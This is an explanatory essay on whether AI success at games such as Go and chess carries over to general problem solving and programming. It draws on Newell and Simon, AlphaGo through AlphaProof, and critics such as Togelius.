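# Whether AI that beats humans at games will beat them at general problem solving, and what kind of skill programming is

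## What the question asks

General problem solving is the ability to find a way to reach a goal, across many kinds of task, without a prepared method. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to build machines with this ability since the 1950s, and games have been one of their main testing grounds. Machines now beat the strongest human players at chess, Go and several other games. People have long argued about whether machines will also surpass humans at general problem solving. Computer programming is the usual test case because it looks like fairly pure problem solving.

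That argument joins two claims. The first is that more of whatever took machines past the best game players will also take them past people at general problem solving. The second is that programming is mainly general problem solving and, to a lesser degree, knowledge of programming languages and of the subject the program deals with.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. If programming is mostly knowledge, machines might still become general problem solvers, through games or otherwise, but their success at programming would be weak evidence of it, since a very large memory would explain that success just as well. If programming is problem solving but skill gained from games doesn't transfer to other problems, a machine that programs well would have learned to solve problems some other way, for instance from the enormous stock of text and code that people have written.

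AI programs have already beaten human champions at chess and Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, dates the chess win to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, completed a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in Seoul on 15 March 2016, when specialists thought even grandmaster-level play was ten years away. It beat another champion, Ke Jie, in 2017. Plaat also counts checkers, poker and StarCraft among the breakthroughs. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates AlphaStar, which plays the real-time war game StarCraft II, to 2019. Plaat describes his subject as "one kind of intelligence", the kind that two-player strategy games require, and Luo and colleagues treat strength in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, so neither work treats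 these successes as a record of general ability.

### What a problem is

The standard definition of a problem comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began programming computers to solve problems in the mid-1950s. A problem has a start state, a goal and a set of permitted steps, called operators, that turn one state into another. Solving it means searching among the states for a path from the start to the goal. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's review of their theory as it stood in 1970, distinguishes the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is the solver's own picture of the problem. The search takes place in the problem space.

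One of their examples is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and DONALD plus GERALD must equal ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. The other nine letters can be matched to the remaining nine digits in 362,880 ways. Trying them all at five a minute would take over a month, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They start with the column that has the fewest possibilities, and a rule of thumb like this for choosing where to look is called a heuristic. In the far right column, 5 plus 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column, which narrows the possibilities there.

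The size of the search space has little effect on how hard people find a problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one, four discs allow only 81 arrangements, yet adults find it hard. Five discs allow 243, and most people find that very difficult. Chess has perhaps 10<sup>120</sup> possibilities, and people play it well. Simon and Newell's explanation is that a person examines only about ten states a minute, so a few thousand states might as well be infinitely many, and success depends on the information that guides the search.

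Newell and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver with J. C. Shaw in 1957, and their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958. The program worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, applied an operator relevant to that difference, then compared again. If the operator did not fit the current state, making it fit became a subgoal. They called the program general because its procedure was not tied to a particular subject. In principle it could work on any problem that could be stated in the right formal terms, and it was especially well suited to proofs in logic.

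The weak point was that people had to write out the problem first. They supplied the states, the operators and the information about which operator reduced which difference, so much of the work was done before the program started. Simon and Newell acknowledged this gap in the wider theory, claiming only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people construct a problem space for a new task. They also show how much the choice of problem space can affect the difficulty of a problem. Suppose someone wants to know the fewest matches needed for a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants. Searching through all possible draws is hopeless, but no search is needed once they notice that each match removes one player and 108 must go, so the answer is 108.

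Simon and Newell argued, rightly it seems, that real problem solving involves more than choosing the representation. People who have solved one chess problem already have the problem space for the next one, but they still don't find it trivial.

Later judgments of the General Problem Solver are mixed, including those of its makers. By 1970 Simon and Newell regarded means-ends analysis as a special case of something broader. In *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Simon describes Newell as increasingly occupied with the "limitations and inflexibilities" of their early programs. In *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), Ohlsson concludes that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed. He finds their account of problem solving as heuristic search "seriously incomplete", but still the core of what psychologists know about solving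 unfamiliar problems.

For a time, knowledge took the place of general strategies. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates a dispute over "search versus knowledge" to the years 1965 to 1980. Some researchers believed that intelligence consisted less in searching well than in having a great deal of specific expertise, and they built expert systems, programs full of facts and rules about one field. Newell observed that these programs still searched, except when the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge the builders had put in. He warns readers that he was a party to the dispute, which is a reason to discount his account a little, but his way of settling it is useful. He wrote that an intelligent system searches the problem space for a solution and searches its own memory for knowledge to guide the first search. The disagreement about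 programming is largely about which of those searches contributes more.

### The machines and the vocabulary

The systems that now write programs are language models. A language model is a neural network, roughly a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained to predict what comes next in a text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering.

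Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score higher. Games suit this method because a win can be scored without human judgment. So can some other tasks, such as writing code that must pass a test. Researchers call a score that a program can compute a verifiable reward. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Game programs often combine self-play with tree search, as AlphaGo did, looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one.

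A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs, read the results and try again. It depends on a harness, the software around the model that shows it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness matters when interpreting a score. Luo and colleagues point out that a model gets different help when it issues commands through a purpose-built interface than when it has to use a keyboard and mouse, even in the same game.

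Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by practice on another. It is near transfer if the tasks are alike, such as two variants of chess, and far transfer if they are not, such as chess and tax law. The claim that AI will progress from games to general problem solving can rest on transfer, or on the weaker idea that the same learning procedure can be reused on new tasks. Luo and colleagues distinguish reusing a procedure from reusing what a system has learned. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, used one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model for each, so practice on one did not help with the others. This kind of result supports the view that one procedure will work on many tasks, provided each offers enough practice and a score, but not the view that being good at games makes a machine better at anything else.

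The last term, out of distribution, describes a task unlike the examples a system trained on. Chess with a new rule for the knight is out of distribution for a program trained on ordinary chess, and writing in a programming language invented last week probably is for a language model. General problem solving, as defined above, largely means performing well on such tasks. It can be hard to establish that a task is out of distribution for a language model, since these models have trained on so much of what people have written.

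### An invoice program

A small case makes the claim about programming more concrete. A company sells goods in several countries and wants a program that takes an order and issues an invoice with the correct sales tax. In Newell and Simon's terms the start state is the company's present software, the operators are changes to the code, and the goal is a program whose invoices the customers and the tax authorities will accept. The work might include these steps:

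| Step | What it mainly calls on |
|---|---|
| Divide the job into reading the order, choosing the tax, adding up and printing | General reasoning |
| Write each part as a valid program | Knowledge of the language |
| Store money in an exact decimal form, because ordinary binary fractions cannot hold 0.10 exactly | Knowledge of the language |
| Decide which country's tax applies to a sale across a border | Domain knowledge |
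| Decide whether to round the tax on each line or only on the total | Domain knowledge |
| Connect the program to the company's existing order database | Domain knowledge |
| Find out why an occasional invoice is one cent wrong | General reasoning, with help from the rest |

Knowledge of the language covers both its syntax (the rules for what counts as a valid program) and how the language behaves. Domain knowledge covers the subject the program serves and the existing code and libraries. In this case the subject includes much that even a brilliant programmer could not work out without being told. Within the European Union, for example, a business that buys from a seller in another member state usually accounts for the VAT itself, and the seller has to note this on the invoice.

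The rounding step shows how the kinds of skill overlap. If three items cost 0.99 each and the tax is 20 per cent, the tax on one item is 0.198, which rounds to 0.20, so taxing each item separately gives 0.60. The tax on the total of 2.97 is 0.594, which rounds to 0.59. Noticing that the two methods can give different results, and tracing a stray cent to this cause among dozens of possible ones, is the sort of search Newell and Simon described. Which method is correct depends on the tax rules.

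Counting the rows in the table would not settle what programming mainly is, because the tasks take very different amounts of time and their classification depends on who does them. Someone who has built five invoicing systems already has a method for most of this work, so it is hardly a problem for them. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, argued that Newell and Simon's framework needed an addition because it did not by itself account for how problem-solving skill improves with practice.

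The skills a programming task requires also depend on how fully the task is specified. If a client writes every tax rule and rounding convention into the instructions, the programmer no longer needs most of the domain knowledge, and the task becomes closer to contest programming, which consists of short, fully specified algorithmic puzzles graded by hidden tests. Success at contest programming is therefore better evidence of reasoning ability than of skill at professional software work, where programmers often have to find out the rules themselves.

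### What "surpass humans" could mean

In chess, AI clearly beat humans when a machine defeated the world's best player at that one task. Beating humans at general problem solving could mean at least four things, some much harder to achieve than others.

Surpassing the median person is a low standard wherever most people have no training. The median person cannot write the invoice program, so a machine that writes even a poor one surpasses them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo met the standard of surpassing the best expert, which in programming would mean outdoing the best engineers who also know tax. Surpassing humans at every task is far more demanding, because the claim fails if people still handle even one kind of problem better.

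The remaining candidate is learning as fast as a human does. A machine might exceed every expert in a field after millions of practice attempts and still learn a new game more slowly than a child. Some tests measure this as action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to finish a task compared with a human. One such test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games without written instructions. If general problem solving means coping without a prepared method, learning speed seems more central to it than peak skill, because a system that needs a million attempts at a new task has, in effect, had a method prepared for it by the time it succeeds.

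A forecast of general AI makes sense only alongside the definition the forecasters were given. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a user named Anthony (2020) asked *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The definition requires a single unified system that meets several criteria, each of which at least some humans can meet. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question with the same terms. Its first criterion is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person through a conversation that may include text, images and audio. The definition requires one system to have a broad range of abilities, at a level well above the median person on some tasks but short of the best expert on every task.

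In late October 2025 the Metaculus estimate was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page gives September 2032, and Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 in late July 2026. The central date therefore moved only about eight months earlier over that period. The October range was nearly seventeen years wide, so the forecasters were far less certain than a single date suggests. The date also does not bear on either of the two claims, because a system could meet such criteria even if work on games contributed nothing to it.

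## The case that success at games leads to general problem solving

People who expect machines to go from games to general problem solving give three arguments. The first is that machines keep acquiring abilities that critics said were beyond them. The second is that the algorithm that won at Go also works on problems outside games. The third is that a system can't play Go that well without having learned to reason, and that it could apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

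These arguments need different evidence. Only the argument from skill requires that skill at games transfer to other problems. The trend could continue even if each victory required a new invention, and the method could spread to many fields even if each system worked only in its own.

AI has beaten humans at one game after another. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, lists superhuman programs for chess, checkers, Othello, backgammon and Scrabble. But those programs did not all work the same way. The chess, checkers and Othello programs stopped their search early and estimated who stood better, while the backgammon and Scrabble programs played out many continuations to the end and averaged the results. A series of victories won by different methods is weak evidence that another will follow, especially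 when every game in the series has fixed rules and a clear winner. The argument from the trend is much stronger if one method accounts for many of the victories, so it depends mostly on the method.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can search Go exhaustively. AlphaGo used two neural networks to shrink the search. Its policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability, which let the search concentrate on a few moves. Its value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search did not have to continue to the end of the game.

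Silver, Huang and their co-authors first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with a previous best of 44 per cent. They then trained a copy of this network to win games against its own earlier versions, and the copy came to beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. The improved copy played millions of games against itself, and a value network learned from these to predict the winner. The team used only one position from each game because, when they had trained on complete human games, the network memorised the results, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the games it had seen.

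During play, a tree search combined these parts. It repeatedly started from the current position and followed a line of moves until it reached a position it had not examined. It evaluated that position by averaging the value network's score with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game, then updated its estimate of every move along the line.

At each step of the line, the search took the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move so far, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). U is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried:

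U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the formula in this form. The paper describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used almost the same rule as AlphaGo.

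Suppose the search has made 100 visits to three candidate moves, and c is 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

A has the best average so far, but the search tries B next because it has explored B much less. If that simulation goes badly and returns −0.55, B's average drops to 0.02 and its total to about 0.164, so the search tries A next. C keeps a large bonus because the search has barely explored it, so the search will eventually try it again. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

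This is heuristic search of the kind Newell and Simon described, except that the program learned its heuristics from data. Much of the data came from people. The policy network trained on human games guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a more varied set of good moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a larger version with a similar design beat Lee Sedol the following March.

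### How search results became training targets

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, starting from random play. It also dropped the playouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board, and merged the two networks into one that produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of the winner.

The central idea is to train the network on the results of a search it guides, because that search usually picks better moves than the network would on its own. Suppose that after 1,600 simulations the search has visited move A in the table 400 times, B 1,120 times and C 80 times, which gives proportions of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network had assigned them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so training moves its proportions towards the search's. After the game, training also moves the network's estimate for that position towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next searches stronger,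 and those searches provide better targets.

In symbols, training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty that discourages overfitting. Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π stands for the search's proportions and p for the network's probabilities. If the network rated the position at 0.10 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81. The second term is about 1.09 in the example, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly.

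After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored some that were new to human players. It was oddly slow to learn ladders, long chains of captures that human beginners learn early.

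After a longer training run, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, so the network had learned a great deal about Go. But the remaining 2,130 points came from search, which relied on an exact simulation of the game, and such simulations are often unavailable outside games.

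### Removing the game-specific parts

AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge of Go built in. Its network's structure matched the grid of the board, its training exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, and its designers had tuned the search settings for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the use of symmetry and the tuning for each game. AlphaZero used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Apart from the encoding of the board and moves, only the amount of random exploration changed between games, depending on how many legal moves a game typically offers.

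Chess was a fair test because it suits such a network less well than Go does. The rules of chess depend on where a piece stands and which way it is moving, and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that its network was very good at choosing which positions to examine. Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

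"General" here describes the algorithm. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, so the one that mastered chess had no training in shogi. This result supports the argument from method about as well as any in game playing, but it is almost no evidence for the argument from skill.

MuZero went further by planning without the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns observations into an internal state, the second predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward after a given action, and the third predicts good moves and the likely outcome. The internal state only has to be useful for predicting rewards, outcomes and moves, so it doesn't have to resemble the real board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly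 exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

| Program | What the designers removed | What they still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, playouts, hand-designed board features | The rules, the board's grid and symmetries, search settings tuned for Go |
| AlphaZero | Use of symmetry, search settings tuned for each game | The rules, an encoding of each board and its moves |
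| MuZero | The rules as a simulator for planning | The real game to practise on, and its score |

MuZero is the most relevant of these programs to ordinary problems, because nobody has a rulebook for how customers or proteins behave. But even a version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per Atari game, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, to reach a median score about seven times that of human testers. Looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gains there levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. The method also did not address poker or other games in which players hide information from each other.

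### From Go to mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that the method works outside games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. It is built around Lean, a language in which people write proofs that a computer can check. The position is the list of facts established and goals still to prove, a move is one step of reasoning written as a Lean command, and a proof that Lean accepts counts as a win. Each move loses a point, so shorter proofs score higher. One network proposes moves and estimates how far the position is from a finished proof, and a tree search uses both outputs, much as AlphaZero's did.

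Hubert's team had to add several things that board games do not need:

- There is no single starting position from which self-play could reach all of mathematics. The team used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements, which gave AlphaProof something to practise on.
- Reasoning steps are open-ended text, so the search samples likely steps instead of scoring every legal one. It also has to handle proofs that split into parts, all of which need proving.
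- The network did not start from nothing. It first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics, then imitated roughly 300,000 steps from proofs written by people.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations, some simpler and some more general, and trained on those before returning to the original. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, it solved 33 per cent with two minutes of computing on a single chip and 58 per cent after this extra training, which averaged 500 chip-days per problem. The definition of general problem solving in section one requires success without a prepared method. AlphaProof did use a prepared method, but it prepared that method itself, using a great deal of computing. Human mathematicians also try easier versions of a problem, though far fewer.

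At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives their joint score as 28 points out of 42, one below the threshold for gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof eliminated the wrong ones.

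AlphaProof takes much from game-playing systems, including its training loop, its search and its learned estimate of the distance to the goal. But it also depended on human text and proofs, which AlphaZero did not use. Its designers applied the method to mathematics only after restoring some of the human knowledge that earlier steps had removed.

The influence of game-playing AI is harder to trace in the 2025 results. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a Google language model given extra time to reason, scored 35 out of 42 at that year's olympiad, enough for gold. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that it worked "end-to-end in natural language" and within the time limit. In a later interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he described Deep Think as converting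 the problem into formal language, which sounds more like AlphaProof. The 2025 statement is probably more reliable, since he made it specifically to explain that result.

Google's system used reinforcement learning aimed at multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, according to The Decoder, and it followed several lines of thought in parallel. It also had a collection of good solutions to earlier olympiad problems, although a DeepMind researcher said a version without them reached the same score. These features only broadly resemble AlphaGo's, and they differ from a method in which a network and a tree search improve each other through self-play.

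OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the same olympiad and credited a "general-purpose reasoning" language model, in a statement quoted in Neowin's *Google's Gemini matches OpenAI, securing 'gold-medal standard' at Math Olympiad* (2025). Willison (2025) points out in his blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the two companies had identical scores and both failed on the sixth problem. So a year after AlphaProof, systems did better than it had without using a formal proof checker. Reinforcement learning may well have been essential to both, but the parts of AlphaGo specific to board games apparently were not.

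By 2026 the most advanced AI systems were working on research problems. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe Deep Think solving professional problems in mathematics, physics and computer science under the direction of experts. These results support the argument from trend, although the experts' direction makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed. They are weak evidence for the argument from method, because a solved problem does not show how the developer trained the model.

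### Hassabis and Silver on what the method can reach

Hassabis (2026) makes the fullest recent case for a path from games to general intelligence. In *From games to biology and beyond*, published on the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, he argues that AlphaGo showed that AI was ready for real scientific problems. His favourite example is move 37 of the second game, which commentators took for a mistake but which proved decisive about a hundred moves later. He sees it as evidence that a machine can go beyond imitating experts. He then traces a line from AlphaGo to systems for mathematics, for discovering algorithms and for predicting the shapes of proteins. He heads the company that built all of these systems, so he has an obvious interest in presenting them this way, but most of the results he cites are impressive regardless.

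The links in that line vary in strength. AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's algorithm, but AlphaFold, the protein system for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over decades, so its success did not come from self-play. By Hassabis's account in the interview, AlphaFold and AlphaGo both use a learned model to narrow an enormous range of possibilities to a few plausible ones. An average protein could fold in roughly 10<sup>300</sup> ways, and a Go board has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. If the method is no more than that, it applies very widely, but we can then infer less from AlphaGo's victory about any particular new use of it.

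Hassabis and Manyika also say that these techniques suit problems with a vast space of combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Many scientific problems meet these conditions. The invoice program from section one meets them only partly. The space of possible programs is vast and examples of code are plentiful, but the objective is clear only once someone has turned the tax rules and the client's wishes into tests.

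Hassabis concedes that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized", and he expects general intelligence to need a combination of large multimodal models such as Gemini, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools. He also writes that true invention "will require something more" than move 37, because a general system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just find a brilliant new strategy within it. In the interview he proposes a similar test, in which a system with no knowledge from after 1910 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

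This admission follows from his own conditions, because nobody has a score for how deep or elegant a new game is. Hubert and colleagues reach a similar limit in mathematics. Their problems drew on a fixed library of known concepts, while research often requires new concepts and a sense of which ones are interesting. The admission matters less when the goal is already given, as it is for most of the problem solving discussed here, than when the hard part is finding a good way to describe the problem, as in Simon and Newell's tennis example.

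David Silver, lead author on the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers, takes a bolder position in *Reward is Enough* (2021), written with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. The paper proposes that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language, social skill and generalisation. For example, a squirrel that must avoid hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels. On this view, no one has to design those abilities separately, because achieving the squirrel's single goal requires all of them.

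That is a stronger claim than the argument from method, and it depends heavily on the environment. Go rewards reading the board and planning ahead, but not understanding a sentence or dealing with a difficult client. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a system trained only on Go will acquire only the abilities Go demands. This gives reason for hope about reinforcement learning in richer environments, but hardly supports the argument from skill. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that such learning would be fast. Evolution took a very long time to produce squirrels, so a claim about what reward can eventually produce is compatible with almost any forecast of how long it will take.

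### Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, drew a different lesson in early 2016, after the news of the win over Fan Hui and before the match with Lee Sedol. He thought the result was evidence about how hard general intelligence is to build, though he did not think AlphaGo's algorithm would itself lead to it. The methods that worked in chess had failed in Go, and human masters play Go largely by intuition, which comes from a brain whose way of learning works across many subjects. If neural networks could now do something similar, and if a single design could also learn many old video games, then perhaps human intelligence is simpler than people had assumed, and researchers had found some of its basic principles. He also stressed that the result came roughly ten years ahead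 of the trend.

He suggested that the next sign might be a similar sudden jump in machine programming, still short of human level but enough to do tasks that people had thought impossibly hard for AI.

A critic replied that the same argument could have been made several times before, and would have been premature each time. When programs first beat the best players at checkers and chess, people could have said that searching through combinations was the foundation of intelligence and that only better heuristics were missing. Programs still could not beat the best Go players, but people could have dismissed this because Go players use the same kind of brain as chess players. They could have made the argument again when Go programs reached strong amateur level, since professionals have the same kind of brain as amateurs. The critic added that board games are a small and unusual part of what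 people do with their minds, and that people can learn from a single example or in a world that keeps changing, which neural networks then did badly.

The critic is right that people using the same brain for Go and for everything else does not show that a machine good at Go uses a method good for everything else. Another participant defended that inference by noting that the same brain circuitry handles vision and most other thinking. The critic answered that the same laptop runs a spreadsheet and a video game. That reply seems decisive, because a program is not general just because it runs on general hardware.

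The comparison with chess is weaker. Yudkowsky had said that Deep Blue's victory was not a sign of this kind. Deep Blue judged positions by features that experts had written for chess, and moving it to another game would have taken a great deal of work, whereas AlphaGo had learned to judge positions. In January 2016 it was still unclear how much that difference would matter, and the critic could reasonably doubt it. By the end of 2017 AlphaZero had applied almost the same algorithm to chess and shogi, and nothing comparable had followed Deep Blue. Another sceptic remarked in 2016 that nobody would teach AlphaGo to solve differential equations without first turning them into a two-player strategy game. AlphaProof later did something close to this for olympiad mathematics, with one player instead of two. The sceptic was right that problems would have to be turned into games first, but underestimated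 how many could be.

Yudkowsky's suggestion about programming has held up quite well, although he gave no date or threshold that would make it a strict test. Luong and Mirrokni report that an updated Deep Think reached a gold-medal standard at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which would have looked out of reach in 2016. This fits his broad claim that machine intelligence was easier to build than people thought. But the model had learned from a huge store of human writing before any reinforcement learning began, so its result gives less support to the idea that AlphaGo in particular had shown how to build it. It also leaves open whether the model solved the problems mostly by reasoning or mostly by drawing on what people had already written.

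## The case that success at games stays within games

The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) noted that neither AlphaGo nor Deep Blue could play checkers without retraining, "much less make coffee or tie their shoelaces". According to the review *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020), building an algorithm that quickly learns any game, or that transfers skill from one game to another, was still an unsolved challenge. Sceptics don't expect further victories to change this, because most of what makes a program superhuman at one game is useless outside it.

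Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, made this argument with several colleagues in a 2026 paper. He thinks researchers read too much into mastery of a few games chosen in advance, but he supports using games in AI research. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he called video games the best testbed for AI and wrote that a machine able to play almost any of them and create a wide variety of new ones would be intelligent by any reasonable standard. He also helped create a competition in which programs had to play games that the programs' designers had not seen.

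### Why each kind of player stays narrow

The paper examines reinforcement learning, planning and language models, and finds a different obstacle for each. Systems trained by reinforcement learning become expert only in the exact situations they practised, according to *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, NYU Tandon's own account of the paper. Just shifting the colours or positions on the screen can make them useless.

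This is because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a high score, even if it was a response to something irrelevant in the game. If every door in a game is red, heading for red things scores as well as heading for doors, so training doesn't favor one habit over the other. The two habits lead to different actions only when the system encounters a door of another color.

Cobbe and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on some levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels, and tested them on others. Even agents that had practised on 16,000 levels did somewhat worse on new ones. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, then moved it. The agents often ran past the coin to the end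 of the level. More varied training helps, but it produces near transfer at best, because the new levels are still part of the same game.

Planning programs depend less on past training and can be more general. In general game playing competitions, programs running on ordinary laptops receive a game's rules, written in a formal language, only when play begins. A program can work out from those rules what any move leads to, so it can start searching at once.

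Somebody has to give a planning program the rules of the game, or a simulator that predicts the result of each move quickly and accurately. Most modern video games offer neither. Suppose a planner tried 1,600 continuations before each decision, as AlphaGo Zero did, and each continuation took ten seconds to play because the game runs only at normal speed. One decision would take almost four and a half hours. A learned model like MuZero's can run faster, but its errors accumulate. If each predicted step has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a forecast of 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of being right throughout.

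Language models can write a playable game from a single prompt, but they are much worse at playing one. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes what Togelius said after updating a game-playing benchmark for these models: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." He and his colleagues think the models probably fail because they learned from text and not from sequences of game states and actions. The models also lack a good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play.

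Some language models have done well at famous games, but often with a harness that engineers made for that game, and their performance drops sharply without it. Scores achieved with such a harness partly reflect the engineers' work.

The limits are easier to see when the harness gives the model less help. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a testbed built on Pokémon games, adds subsystems that start with no knowledge of the game and grow as the model plays. Its agent quickly obtained a first Pokémon in Pokémon Crystal, a commercial release, but never did so in Pokémon Prism, a fan-made game in the same style. People have written a great deal about Crystal, so the model's training text probably helped, but with only two games compared, the reason could also be that Prism is harder.

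### A test from the game store

Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether a machine can play and win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam, a large online shop for PC games, or on Apple's App Store. The machine may not train on those games beforehand, and it gets only as much playing time as a human would need, which NYU Tandon puts at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player. Using a sales chart prevents researchers from picking games that suit their methods. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper as saying that the field is "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this challenge.

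The same article roughly compares learning speeds. An agent trained by curiosity-based reinforcement learning, which rewards exploring the unfamiliar, may need four million keyboard actions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play. The average person works out even totally new mechanics in under ten hours. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since someone can understand a game long before finishing it. The fourfold difference is also smaller than one might expect given MuZero's 39 days per Atari game. The agent's bigger handicap is that it would normally have to learn the next game from scratch.

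The test favors humans because, as the paper itself acknowledges, good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". Someone who has spent twenty years around doors, ladders and angry dogs has a fair idea of what each will do in a game before playing it, and a count of playing hours leaves out that experience. A machine could fail because it lacks this background and still be good at finding a way to a goal. But people also design offices, forms and software for other people, so a machine will need much of the same background to do ordinary work.

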